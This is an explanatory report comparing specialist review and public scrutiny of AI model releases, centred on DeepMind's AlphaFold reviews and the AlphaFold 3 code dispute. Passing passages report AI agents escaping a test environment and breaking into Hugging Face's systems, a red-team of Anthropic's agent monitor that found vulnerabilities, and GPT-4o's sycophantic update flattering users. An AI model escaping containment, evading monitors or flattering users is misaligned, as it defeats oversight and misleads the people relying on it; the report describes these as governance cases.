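# Specialist review and public scrutiny in the release of AI models

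## What specialist review and public scrutiny are

Before releasing a model, an AI laboratory has to decide who will examine it. In specialist review, people chosen for their knowledge of a field, such as virology or computer security, study the model or the plan for releasing it, usually in confidence. In public scrutiny, users, independent researchers, journalists, courts and legislatures examine the model without anyone having selected them, and they can publish what they find. A laboratory can use both. How the model is released affects how much either check can still change, and a model is harder to examine the more things it can do.

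### The forms of release

Release means making a model available outside its developer, in any form. The developer can share or withhold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses a similar scale. Five forms of release matter most for this report.

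| Form of release | What outsiders get | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web service | A page or app where they enter requests and read the answers | Yes, by changing the model or switching it off |
| Programming interface (API) | A channel through which their own software sends requests; sometimes also fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose | Yes, and the developer can also limit or close individual accounts |
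| Managed access | The model, or its riskier functions, only for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Yes, while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Staged release | Access that widens in steps, with a check before each step | Yes, up to any step that hands out the weights |
| Open-weight release | A download that anyone can run, study and alter | No |

Managed access and staged release are rules about who gets access to a model and when, so developers combine them with the other forms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a typical sequence. Trusted partners or the public first use the model through an API while the developer looks for dangerous features, and the developer releases the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024),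 staged release also includes giving auditors and expert testers access a step before everyone else.

As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the literature calls this structured access. Switching a service off stops further use, though it does not retrieve what users have already obtained from it.

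Developers have no such switch for open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call these releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual misusers. But copies stored or posted elsewhere keep working, and the developer cannot see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. Managed access to downloadable weights is also fragile, because one approved user can pass the file on. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

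### Narrow and general-purpose models

A narrow model does one kind of task. For example, the AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) write of "a clear boundary" to what the system had to do. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which holds conversations, processes images, and writes and debugs code without fundamental change to the underlying model.

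Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers train a task-specific system on inputs paired with correct answers, so they choose the task before building the model. A general-purpose model learns by predicting missing parts of its training material, such as missing words in a sentence. In doing so, it forms an internal representation of language that is useful for many other tasks.

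Evaluators can test a task-specific system by holding back some data with known answers and counting how often the model gets them right. The test has an obvious target and a bounded range of inputs, and other evaluators can reproduce it. General-purpose models have no such target, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues find the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

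A model's accuracy is easier to test when its task is bounded, but the model can still be harmful. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. Some are design tools that propose new molecules, which may be medicines or toxins.

Not everyone draws the boundary in the same place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of the system, as general-purpose because models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules can be adapted to a variety of tasks. The kind of breadth matters more than the label. AlphaFold 3 is broad within molecular biology, so a laboratory can at least tell which experts to consult. People use general-purpose language models for legal drafting, children's stories and software, and no one profession covers all of that.

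### What examiners look for, and how

Many analyses of a release depend on marginal risk, also called uplift, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and information allow. To calculate it, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a specific scenario, such as a kind of attack, and estimates the risk if no language models were used, based on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. It then estimates the risk with language models, and the difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk.

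A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 attempts at some attack succeed without any AI, and that a new model would raise this to 14. Its marginal risk is 4 in 1,000. If a rival's model has already raised the figure to 13, the new model adds only 1 in 1,000. The increase from each release can look small even as the total grows. Ten releases that each add 1 in 1,000 would double the original rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about successive open-weight releases.

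Examiners gather evidence mainly through pre-deployment evaluation and red teaming. Pre-deployment evaluation is structured testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Evaluators set tasks that bear on a risk, run the model on them and score the results, so they can compare models. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer who gets a refusal rephrases the request, or splits it into innocent-looking pieces, and tries again. Red teaming can therefore find failures that a fixed set of tasks would miss, but a failed attack does not show that the model would withstand other attacks.

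*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "audit" more narrowly than people often do. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The paper uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true.

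Much of what outsiders know about a model's testing comes from its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards often cite outside testers, but the developer writes the cards. Brundage and colleagues observe that such public information rarely gives precise test conditions or lets a reader tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

### Specialist review in five questions

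Two procedures called expert review can have little in common beyond the name. Comparing them requires knowing who picks the reviewers, what the reviewers may see, how long they have, whether they can block the release, and what the public gets to read.

The developer usually chooses the specialists. It may well know best which expertise it lacks, but it often controls more than who reviews the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which many "external" assessments were hybrids. The developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of negative results.

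Reviewers' access can range from a written release plan to the model's internals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators of the most capable models have so far worked through an API, much as a customer would. It argues for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get access comparable to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents.

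Time limits matter because reviewers seldom know at the start what they will need to look into. A fixed period lets both sides plan, but it may run out just as something unexpected turns up. A review can instead run until the reviewers have met agreed criteria, or it can be continuous. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous review because developers' systems change so fast.

Reviewers generally advise on whether to block a release, and the developer decides. The strongest remedy that Charnock and colleagues set out is escalation, in which the evaluator takes an unresolved concern to a senior employee, then to the board, and in grave cases to a government body. Escalation may reach someone with the power to act, but it gives the reviewer no veto.

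The public may see a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that a review took place, or nothing. Contracts differ in how much the developer may redact, and some proposals include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings.

### Public scrutiny in the same five questions

Public scrutiny comes from people who use the model, study it, report on it or have a grievance against it. Nobody selects them, though many are experts. A virologist who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative is engaged in public scrutiny, but she would be a specialist reviewer if the developer had invited her to test it.

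Public scrutiny relies on what the developer has made public, mainly the product and its documents. If the weights are open, outsiders can also examine the inside of the model. Courts and legislatures can sometimes compel developers to disclose more. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessment today relies on public information and public products. They judge it valuable but insufficient, because major risks may not be visible from the outside.

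Public scrutiny can continue for as long as people use the model, and it can reveal problems that appear only after months of use. But most of it cannot begin until release, when any harm can also begin.

Critics can embarrass a developer over a release, but they cannot block it. A court or legislature may be able to order the developer to stop, but usually only after the model has been released. Such an order can shut down a hosted service, but it does not remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

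Outsiders need no one's approval to publish, but a developer can limit that freedom by suspending the account of a researcher who probes its model or by threatening to sue. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals for a "safe harbor", a commitment that protects good-faith testers from both.

### What each is confused with

The public can scrutinise a model that has not been released. Solaiman distinguishes the model from the components that help others analyse its risks, such as documentation of the training data and the results of evaluations. A developer can publish the documents and withhold the model, so that outsiders can study its safety case in detail but cannot run the model. It also happens that a model is released but many outsiders cannot scrutinise it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning what a developer makes available and to whom, from access, meaning whether people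 have the resources and skill to use it. Weights that anyone may download are still of little use to a researcher with a laptop if they need a data centre to run.

Public scrutiny produces claims about a model that others can check. A failure that one user can repeat is a valid finding, regardless of what most people believe. Public scrutiny differs from a survey of public opinion, which measures what people think about a model or its risks and needs a representative sample.

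People also confuse specialist review with government approval. Approval is a legal decision to let a product go ahead, whereas review supplies evidence or advice to whoever decides. Governments sometimes review models themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American state institutes tested models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then addressed. A law can also require review without making release depend on government approval. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules.

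### Combining the two

Selected experts can work in confidence and then publish their findings for anyone to examine. Charnock and colleagues describe two cases from 2026, both involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) used inside a company. Neither case was a review of a model awaiting release. In March, one member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The work exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR included findings from it in a public report that did not need Anthropic's approval, though the report did not mark every place where supporting context had been removed.

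In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their public report describes their methods, their evidence and the limits on their access, so readers outside OpenAI can judge the reasoning. OpenAI kept the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

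## How AlphaFold was reviewed and released

DeepMind sought outside advice on three models in the AlphaFold family and released each differently. AlphaFold 2 came out in 2021 with open code and weights. AlphaMissense followed in 2023 with open code but no weights. AlphaFold 3 was first released in 2024 as a web service, without code or weights.

### What AlphaFold does and how CASP measured it

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein can do. Finding it in a laboratory is slow and expensive, and AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years to measure how good such predictions are. Teams predict structures that experimenters have only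 recently discovered, so nobody can look up the answers or train a model on them. Assessors then compare each prediction with the experimental structure. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues have since described the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structures as solved.

CASP measures the accuracy of predictions but cannot show whether an accurate prediction would help someone make a toxin, so DeepMind had to ask people about that risk.

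### The AlphaFold 2 review

While preparing for the 2020 contest, staff at DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might succeed. They began to ask how biologists would use it, what harm might follow and how to share it responsibly. Many of the answers lay outside their own expertise, so DeepMind consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. (Biosecurity is protection against serious biological risks, including natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and weapons.)

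DeepMind also had an internal Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They could suggest that a team change or slow its work, or recommend more outside consultation. The committee endorsed the AlphaFold release plan based on the outside experts' advice.

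Three themes came up repeatedly in the consultations: the risk of harm, the reliability of individual predictions, and who would benefit.

DeepMind was initially cautious about potential harm. It considered accidents, deliberate misuse, and how AlphaFold might combine with other technologies. Discussions with experts persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remain. For instance, someone who knows the shape of a toxin still has to make and deliver the toxin. Many of the experts also argued strongly that AlphaFold would do the most good if access were free and widespread. DeepMind's conclusion about harm covered AlphaFold as it then stood, and the company accepted that future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

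AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and DeepMind had considered leaving out low-scoring predictions. Experimental biologists explained that they needed to know which parts of a structure to trust and when to use another method, so DeepMind kept the low-scoring predictions and labelled them. A low score can itself be useful because it can indicate that a stretch of protein has no fixed shape.

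The third theme was fairness between fields. Diseases that mainly affect poor countries attract little research money, and the experts urged DeepMind to offer hands-on help to researchers studying them. DeepMind later formed partnerships with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, and with a centre that develops enzymes to break down plastic.

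The release was very open. DeepMind published two papers in Nature with the code, and soon added an online notebook in which anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a structure. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, it built a free database that people can search without running any software. The database first covered every protein in the human body and by September 2022 held over 200 million structures, covering nearly all catalogued proteins.

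The only source for what the experts said is DeepMind's own account, published the year after the release. The clearest evidence that their advice made a difference is the decision on low-confidence predictions, because DeepMind describes what it might otherwise have done. DeepMind doesn't describe what it might otherwise have done about access, so the experts may have persuaded it to choose an open release or approved one it already favoured.

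DeepMind wrote in 2022 that it knew of no misuse or harm related to AlphaFold. This is mildly reassuring because DeepMind was watching for problems, but it could not see what people did with code they had downloaded.

The open release of AlphaFold 2 also had effects beyond the model that the experts reviewed. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, a group of ten structural and computational biologists, write in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that other researchers extended the AlphaFold 2 code to design proteins and to predict how proteins assemble. AlphaFold 2 itself predicts the structures of proteins and does not design new ones. The design tools that others built with its help raise separate safety questions, which a later section discusses.

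### AlphaMissense and the missing weights

DeepMind was more cautious with its next model in the family, which predicts whether missense variants are harmful. A missense variant is a change of one letter in a person's DNA that swaps one amino acid for another in a protein. Most are harmless, but some cause diseases such as sickle-cell anaemia. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) describes how the developers trained AlphaFold further on variants found in humans and closely related primates. The model learned to treat common variants as benign and unseen variants as harmful.

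The resulting model, AlphaMissense, scores any missense variant between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to cause disease. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible missense variants, 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful. Human experts had confirmed the status of about 0.1%.

DeepMind published the code and the predictions, limiting the predictions to non-commercial use until March 2024, but withheld the trained weights. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, describes the decision in *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, a 2024 opinion piece in Undark. The developers wrote in their paper that they had held parts of the model back to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson cites a press report that DeepMind's responsible AI team assessed the decision with an anonymous "outside biosafety expert".

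That phrase does not specify which applications are unsafe. One plausible concern is that someone with the weights could try the model on non-human proteins, including those of a virus, while the published predictions cover only human proteins.

Johnson thinks publishing the code but withholding the weights was a good compromise. Researchers who doubt the results can retrain the model from the code, though this is slow and expensive, while a malicious user cannot copy it quickly. A well-funded group could also retrain the model to misuse it, so withholding the weights only delays misuse and makes it more expensive.

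The case also shows that DeepMind was willing to restrict a biological model for safety reasons and say so publicly. DeepMind gave a different explanation for AlphaFold 3.

### The AlphaFold 3 review

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and ligands (molecules that bind to a protein, as most drugs do). DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a London company launched in 2021 to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery.

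By then the review had become more formal, as *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues) describes. A responsibility team at DeepMind worked with the developers and outside experts on an ethics and safety assessment. They identified possible risks and benefits and considered how likely and large each might be. An internal body, the Responsibility & Safety Council, then reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release.

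Over the whole development of AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. That total may well include the 30 or so people from the AlphaFold 2 review, so far fewer than 50 may have considered AlphaFold 3 itself.

Griffin and colleagues compared the model with what people could already use, including other AI tools for biology and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of around 200,000 structures that scientists have determined by experiment, some from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not lead to a "material uplift" in risk over other readily available, state-of-the-art tools for predicting structures, and that DeepMind could safely release it.

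They gave general reasons for thinking the danger was low. AlphaFold 3 does not give advice in plain language as a chatbot does, and it does not propose new proteins. Other practitioners had pointed out that would-be attackers have simpler options than AI design, such as toxins that are already easy to obtain. Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, a biological AI model to cause harm in this way.

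This was a judgement of marginal risk, so it depended on which tools were already available. By 2024 these included AlphaFold 2, which anybody could download. DeepMind's own earlier release had therefore helped to set the baseline against which a newer model would look unremarkable.

The safety finding is also in some tension with the scientific claims. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the Nature paper that introduced the model, reported that no public system could handle arbitrary combinations of these types of molecule, so there was nothing to compare it with on that task. Both statements can be true, because a model can do something new for biologists without giving an attacker anything useful. But the safety finding must then rest on a judgement about which abilities matter to an attacker, and DeepMind published that judgement without the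 detailed reasoning or any test results behind it.

The evidence for AlphaFold 3's accuracy was also weaker in one respect than the evidence for AlphaFold 2's, because the developers ran the tests themselves. They trained the model on structures published up to September 2021 and tested it on 8,856 complexes published between May 2022 and January 2023, which is a sensible way to imitate a blind test. For RNA structures, they used targets and rival entries from a later CASP round but did the scoring themselves.

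"Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3" reported several weaknesses in the model. In one benchmark, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness, meaning that part of the molecule came out as its mirror image. The model also sometimes predicted orderly structure in regions of a protein that have none, though usually with a very low confidence score. Outsiders needed to run the model in bulk to find other flaws, which they could not do at first.

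DeepMind added one safety restriction, blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the AlphaFold Server, the free website where scientists could use the model. Griffin and colleagues presented the block as an experiment in screening requests, which might help with later, more powerful models. They did not claim that AlphaFold 3 needed the filter to be safe.

### The dispute over the code

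The Nature paper appeared on May 8, 2024, without the code or the weights. The developers instead supplied pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a programmer would have to turn into working software.

GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, reported that each user could make 10 predictions a day on the server, a limit that later rose to 20. The licence ruled out commercial use. Users also had to choose ligands from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a new drug molecule to see how it would bind.

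These limits affected some researchers far more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a professor at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could get a result by hand. But people who develop new methods need to run many predictions. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, added that many people had studied where AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed, and that nobody could do the same for AlphaFold 3 without the weights.

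Dunbrack had a particular reason to object, because he had reviewed the paper for Nature. He repeatedly asked for the code during the review but did not get it, and he told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. Nature then published a revised version without letting him review it, although he had contacted the journal several times.

Six days after publication, Wankowicz and colleagues submitted an open letter to Nature. Dunbrack was one of its ten authors, and more than 1,050 scientists eventually endorsed it. The letter made three main complaints:

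- Without the code, peer reviewers could not do their job properly.
- The server's limits stopped other scientists from checking the paper's broad claims, above all the claims about drug-like molecules.
- Turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and even then nobody might be able to confirm that the copy matched the original.

The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company using the authority of a scientific journal for results that nobody else could reproduce. They wrote that the level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". The number of signatures shows how widely scientists shared the complaint, but the complaint itself rests on facts anyone could check, such as the daily cap and the missing code.

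Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of Nature, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said that the journal tries to make code available but that its editors allow exceptions after weighing several considerations, including biosecurity and ethics. The authors then supply a substitute, such as pseudocode, that helps others reproduce the work and is available to the peer reviewers.

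Nature also published an editorial that made a different argument. GEN reports that the editors pointed out that private companies fund most of the world's research and do not publish most of it in peer-reviewed journals. They thought it important for journals to work with companies so that more of this research is peer reviewed. A journal that always insists on full disclosure may receive less research from companies.

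Critics replied that this created a double standard. AlQuraishi said that Nature expects academics to provide their source code but had excused an industrial laboratory from doing so. He feared that standards of openness would slip across the field.

DeepMind gave way quickly. After more than 500 people signed the letter, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced on social media that they were working on releasing the model, with its weights, for academic use within six months. The 50 experts had advised DeepMind before the launch, but people it had not consulted prompted this change.

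### Why DeepMind withheld the code

Three possible reasons for withholding the code were easy to confuse during the dispute: safety, commerce and scientific credit.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access. Undark quotes Kohli telling a Nature reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Drug Discovery and Development (2024) reports that Isomorphic had signed deals with the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024, together worth nearly $3 billion. The limits on the server fit this explanation, since the public could not use it to test new drug molecules, as Isomorphic was doing with its partners.

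The safety explanation came mainly from Nature. Skipper said biosecurity was one of the factors editors consider, but did not say it had decided this case. Johnson, who signed the open letter, looked for a statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was the reason and found none. John Jumper of DeepMind, one of the senior authors, reportedly told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks, and Griffin and colleagues had concluded that the model was safe to release.

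DeepMind did not cite safety as a reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's weights, although it had done so for AlphaMissense, and six months later it began to share them. A safety argument would have had some basis, because a developer keeps a lot of control over a hosted model.

Nothing DeepMind said in the dispute suggests that it held back the code to beat its rivals to the next discovery and take the scientific credit. The critics' charge about credit concerned the decision to publish in Nature. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, another author of the letter, told GEN that many companies want the journal's "stamp" of approval. If he is right, DeepMind published a paper for the credit but left out the code for commercial reasons.

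Each reason needs a different kind of check. Biosecurity experts can judge whether a model is dangerous, but they have no special standing to decide how much a company should give up for the sake of science. Nothing in DeepMind's account suggests that it asked them to.

### The later release and the copies

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on November 11, 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could obtain the weights, and only on request, according to a Nature news report extracted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval.

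This was managed access to downloadable weights. Academic scientists could now run the model themselves to test potential drugs, but drug companies still could not. The terms protected Isomorphic's business more than they protected against misuse, because the server's filter does not affect someone who runs the model on their own machine.

In *Addendum*, an update to the paper, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced on November 27 that DeepMind had released the inference code, which runs an already trained model. Training a new version, perhaps on different data, requires more than this code.

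Independent groups had already begun to build their own versions. AlQuraishi's team started within weeks of the paper, working from the published pseudocode. He and Nazim Bouatta of Harvard Medical School had earlier produced OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain. They used it to study how the model performs on shapes it has never seen, and found it quite robust. After training only on alpha helices, it could predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, another common protein structure.

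In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open-source model that can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. By February 2026, models modeled on AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

These models partly address the complaint about reproducibility, since other groups have now shown that the method works. They also show that a developer can control an ability only briefly after describing the method in detail. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, withholding its weights would have delayed the danger by a year or two.

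Later outside benchmarks also showed that AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledges. This weakness matters to drug designers, who often work with unfamiliar molecules. One of the benchmarks, Runs N' Poses, deliberately uses unfamiliar ligands and binding sites. The original server would have been of little use for such a test because it accepted only listed ligands and a few requests a day.

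### How the successors are available

Isomorphic has kept its successor to AlphaFold 3 private. It announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, on February 10, 2026, with a 27-page technical report. The company claims the system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark and predicts how strongly drugs bind more accurately than the best physics-based methods. Isomorphic's drug designers use IsoDDE every day.

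Scientists outside Isomorphic have seen IsoDDE's results but not its method. Jaderberg, now the company's president, told Scientific American that its models are "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company has no plans to explain how. AlQuraishi called the system a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details". In the 2024 dispute, Nature's editors had argued for working with companies so that their research would reach peer review. IsoDDE is an example of company research released without that review, although nobody can say whether stricter or looser journal rules would have changed Isomorphic's decision to withhold the method.

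Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs offer some help to outside partners they choose. Their *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a unit that will use IsoDDE to help governments and non-profit organisations design treatments and other countermeasures during new outbreaks. DeepMind is also giving trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems for work on vaccines.

DeepMind's recent genetics models are more open. AlphaGenome predicts the effects of changes anywhere in human DNA, including the 98% that does not code for proteins. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* puts the code under an open-source licence and the weights under separate terms. In September 2026, DeepMind published AlphaGenome Atlas, a set of predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo* (2026) reports that academics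 can use it for free and that commercial access will come through Google Cloud.

Commercial value explains these differences better than danger does. DeepMind and Isomorphic share most freely with academics, charge or exclude businesses, and keep the most valuable tool for designing drugs to themselves. The exception is AlphaMissense, whose weights DeepMind said it withheld for safety reasons.

### The five questions

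The first section's five questions for comparing reviews apply to DeepMind's two main safety reviews of the AlphaFold family and to Nature's peer review of AlphaFold 3, for which the journal picked the specialists.

| Question | AlphaFold 2 review | AlphaFold 3 safety review | Nature's peer review of AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts? | DeepMind | DeepMind | Nature's editors |
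| What could they examine? | DeepMind did not say | DeepMind did not say, though some helped with the ethics and safety assessment | The manuscript and pseudocode, but not the code |
| How long did they have? | DeepMind did not say | DeepMind did not say | Nature did not say |
| Could they block the release? | DeepMind describes them as advisers; an internal committee endorsed the plan | DeepMind describes them as advisers; an internal council gave feedback | No. Editors decided whether to publish, and DeepMind controlled the model |
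| What could the public read? | A summary of three themes | A seven-page account of the method and conclusion | The paper, and what Dunbrack chose to reveal |

Dunbrack was independent of DeepMind, but he had no working model to test, and his main recommendation was not followed. DeepMind wanted help from its own advisers, and they had more influence, at least over how it presented low-confidence predictions. A reviewer's independence is less useful without access to the model, and Dunbrack could influence the outcome only by making his objection public.

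Much of the advice that experts gave DeepMind remains private. Its accounts of the AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 reviews do not name the outside experts or quote their advice, and the adviser on AlphaMissense is anonymous. Griffin and colleagues summarised the ethics and safety assessment for AlphaFold 3 without publishing its estimates of how likely and how serious each risk was. They also did not list the viral sequences that the server blocks. That secrecy is easy to defend, because the list could show a malicious user which sequences are dangerous.

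It is harder to see why DeepMind recorded no disagreement. It reported that "many experts" argued strongly for free and widespread access to AlphaFold 2, but did not say whether any others argued against it or what they feared.

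## Whether the AlphaFold procedure carries over to general-purpose models

In 2022 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was already applying some of what it had learned from AlphaFold to other releases. The argument for doing this with a general-purpose model is that DeepMind consulted outside experts before it released AlphaFold 2 and knew of no misuse a year later. The developer of a general-purpose model could also identify the experts it needs, show them its plans and follow their advice. Consultation costs little compared with training a large model, and it can reveal dangers before anyone is exposed to them.

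The argument works only if general-purpose models share the features that made the AlphaFold review possible. It rests on six premises:

1. The developer knows in advance what people will use the model for.
2. The developer can list the fields whose experts understand the model's harms.
3. Reviewers have a baseline against which to judge marginal risk.
4. Evaluators can measure whether the model's output is correct.
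5. Anyone who wants to misuse the model needs further skill and equipment.
6. People go on using the same model that the experts reviewed.

A paper that Wang and colleagues presented at a symposium on computer science and law in March 2026 bears on all six. It is about regulation, but reviewers share regulators' difficulty in deciding what exactly they are examining.

### Knowing what the model is for

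The developer of a task-specific system often builds it with the organisation that will use it. Wang and colleagues conclude that both parties can know, or at least foresee, the harms the system might cause. AlphaFold fits this description fairly well, since DeepMind knew that biologists would use it to predict structures. But other researchers later built protein design tools from the AlphaFold 2 code.

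Developers build general-purpose models for other people to customise and reuse, and Wang and colleagues think many of the eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee. OpenAI had this problem with its own product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because far fewer people had used ChatGPT for it a year earlier.

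One could object that this was easy to guess, since people have always taken their troubles to anyone who will listen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against calling too many tasks "new", because a task absent from a model's training objective may still closely resemble its training material. OpenAI had tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health.

A developer can predict how a model will broadly be used and still miss the harm. OpenAI, for example, ran no test for sycophancy before launching an update. Wang and colleagues note that specific outcomes can be unforeseeable even when the broad area of use is predictable. Experts can assess only the uses that someone has thought to describe to them.

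### Listing the fields

DeepMind could make a reasonable list of fields for AlphaFold because most of the harms it worried about involved proteins. The harms of general-purpose models have much less in common. Wang and colleagues discuss four areas of law that these models have opened up or enlarged:

- Copyright, because the models can produce text, images and video that closely resemble protected works.
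- Defamation, because they invent plausible falsehoods about real people.
- Fraud, because they can clone a person's voice.
- Security against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they can gather and explain scattered technical knowledge.

Each area's experts have their own priorities, vocabulary and tolerance for risk. Copyright lawyers have spent decades developing tests for what counts as fair use. Weapons specialists prefer to act before the evidence is complete. An approach that works in one area can be counterproductive in another, so Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a broader range of expertise than task-specific AI.

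The people a model affects are also hard to list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an engineering standard whose list of those affected by self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. That list is long even though a car has one main function. For the most advanced AI models, it can be unclear who will be affected.

A rich company could respond by hiring several hundred advisers instead of 30. That would help with the harms it already knows about, but it wouldn't know whom to invite to find the others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is becoming tailored to large technology companies and the mainly technical experts they employ. Hiring more experts of the same kind would still leave out the harms that fall outside their expertise.

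The company would also have to combine conflicting advice. A biosecurity specialist may want a chatbot to refuse detailed questions about a virus, while a doctor wants it to answer them. Neither has the expertise to settle the matter for the other.

### Finding a baseline

DeepMind compared AlphaFold 3 with existing tools and data that served much the same purpose. This was a sensible baseline, even though an earlier DeepMind release had raised it.

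Developers of general-purpose models use several baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts them into "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers are inconsistent about which kind they mean.

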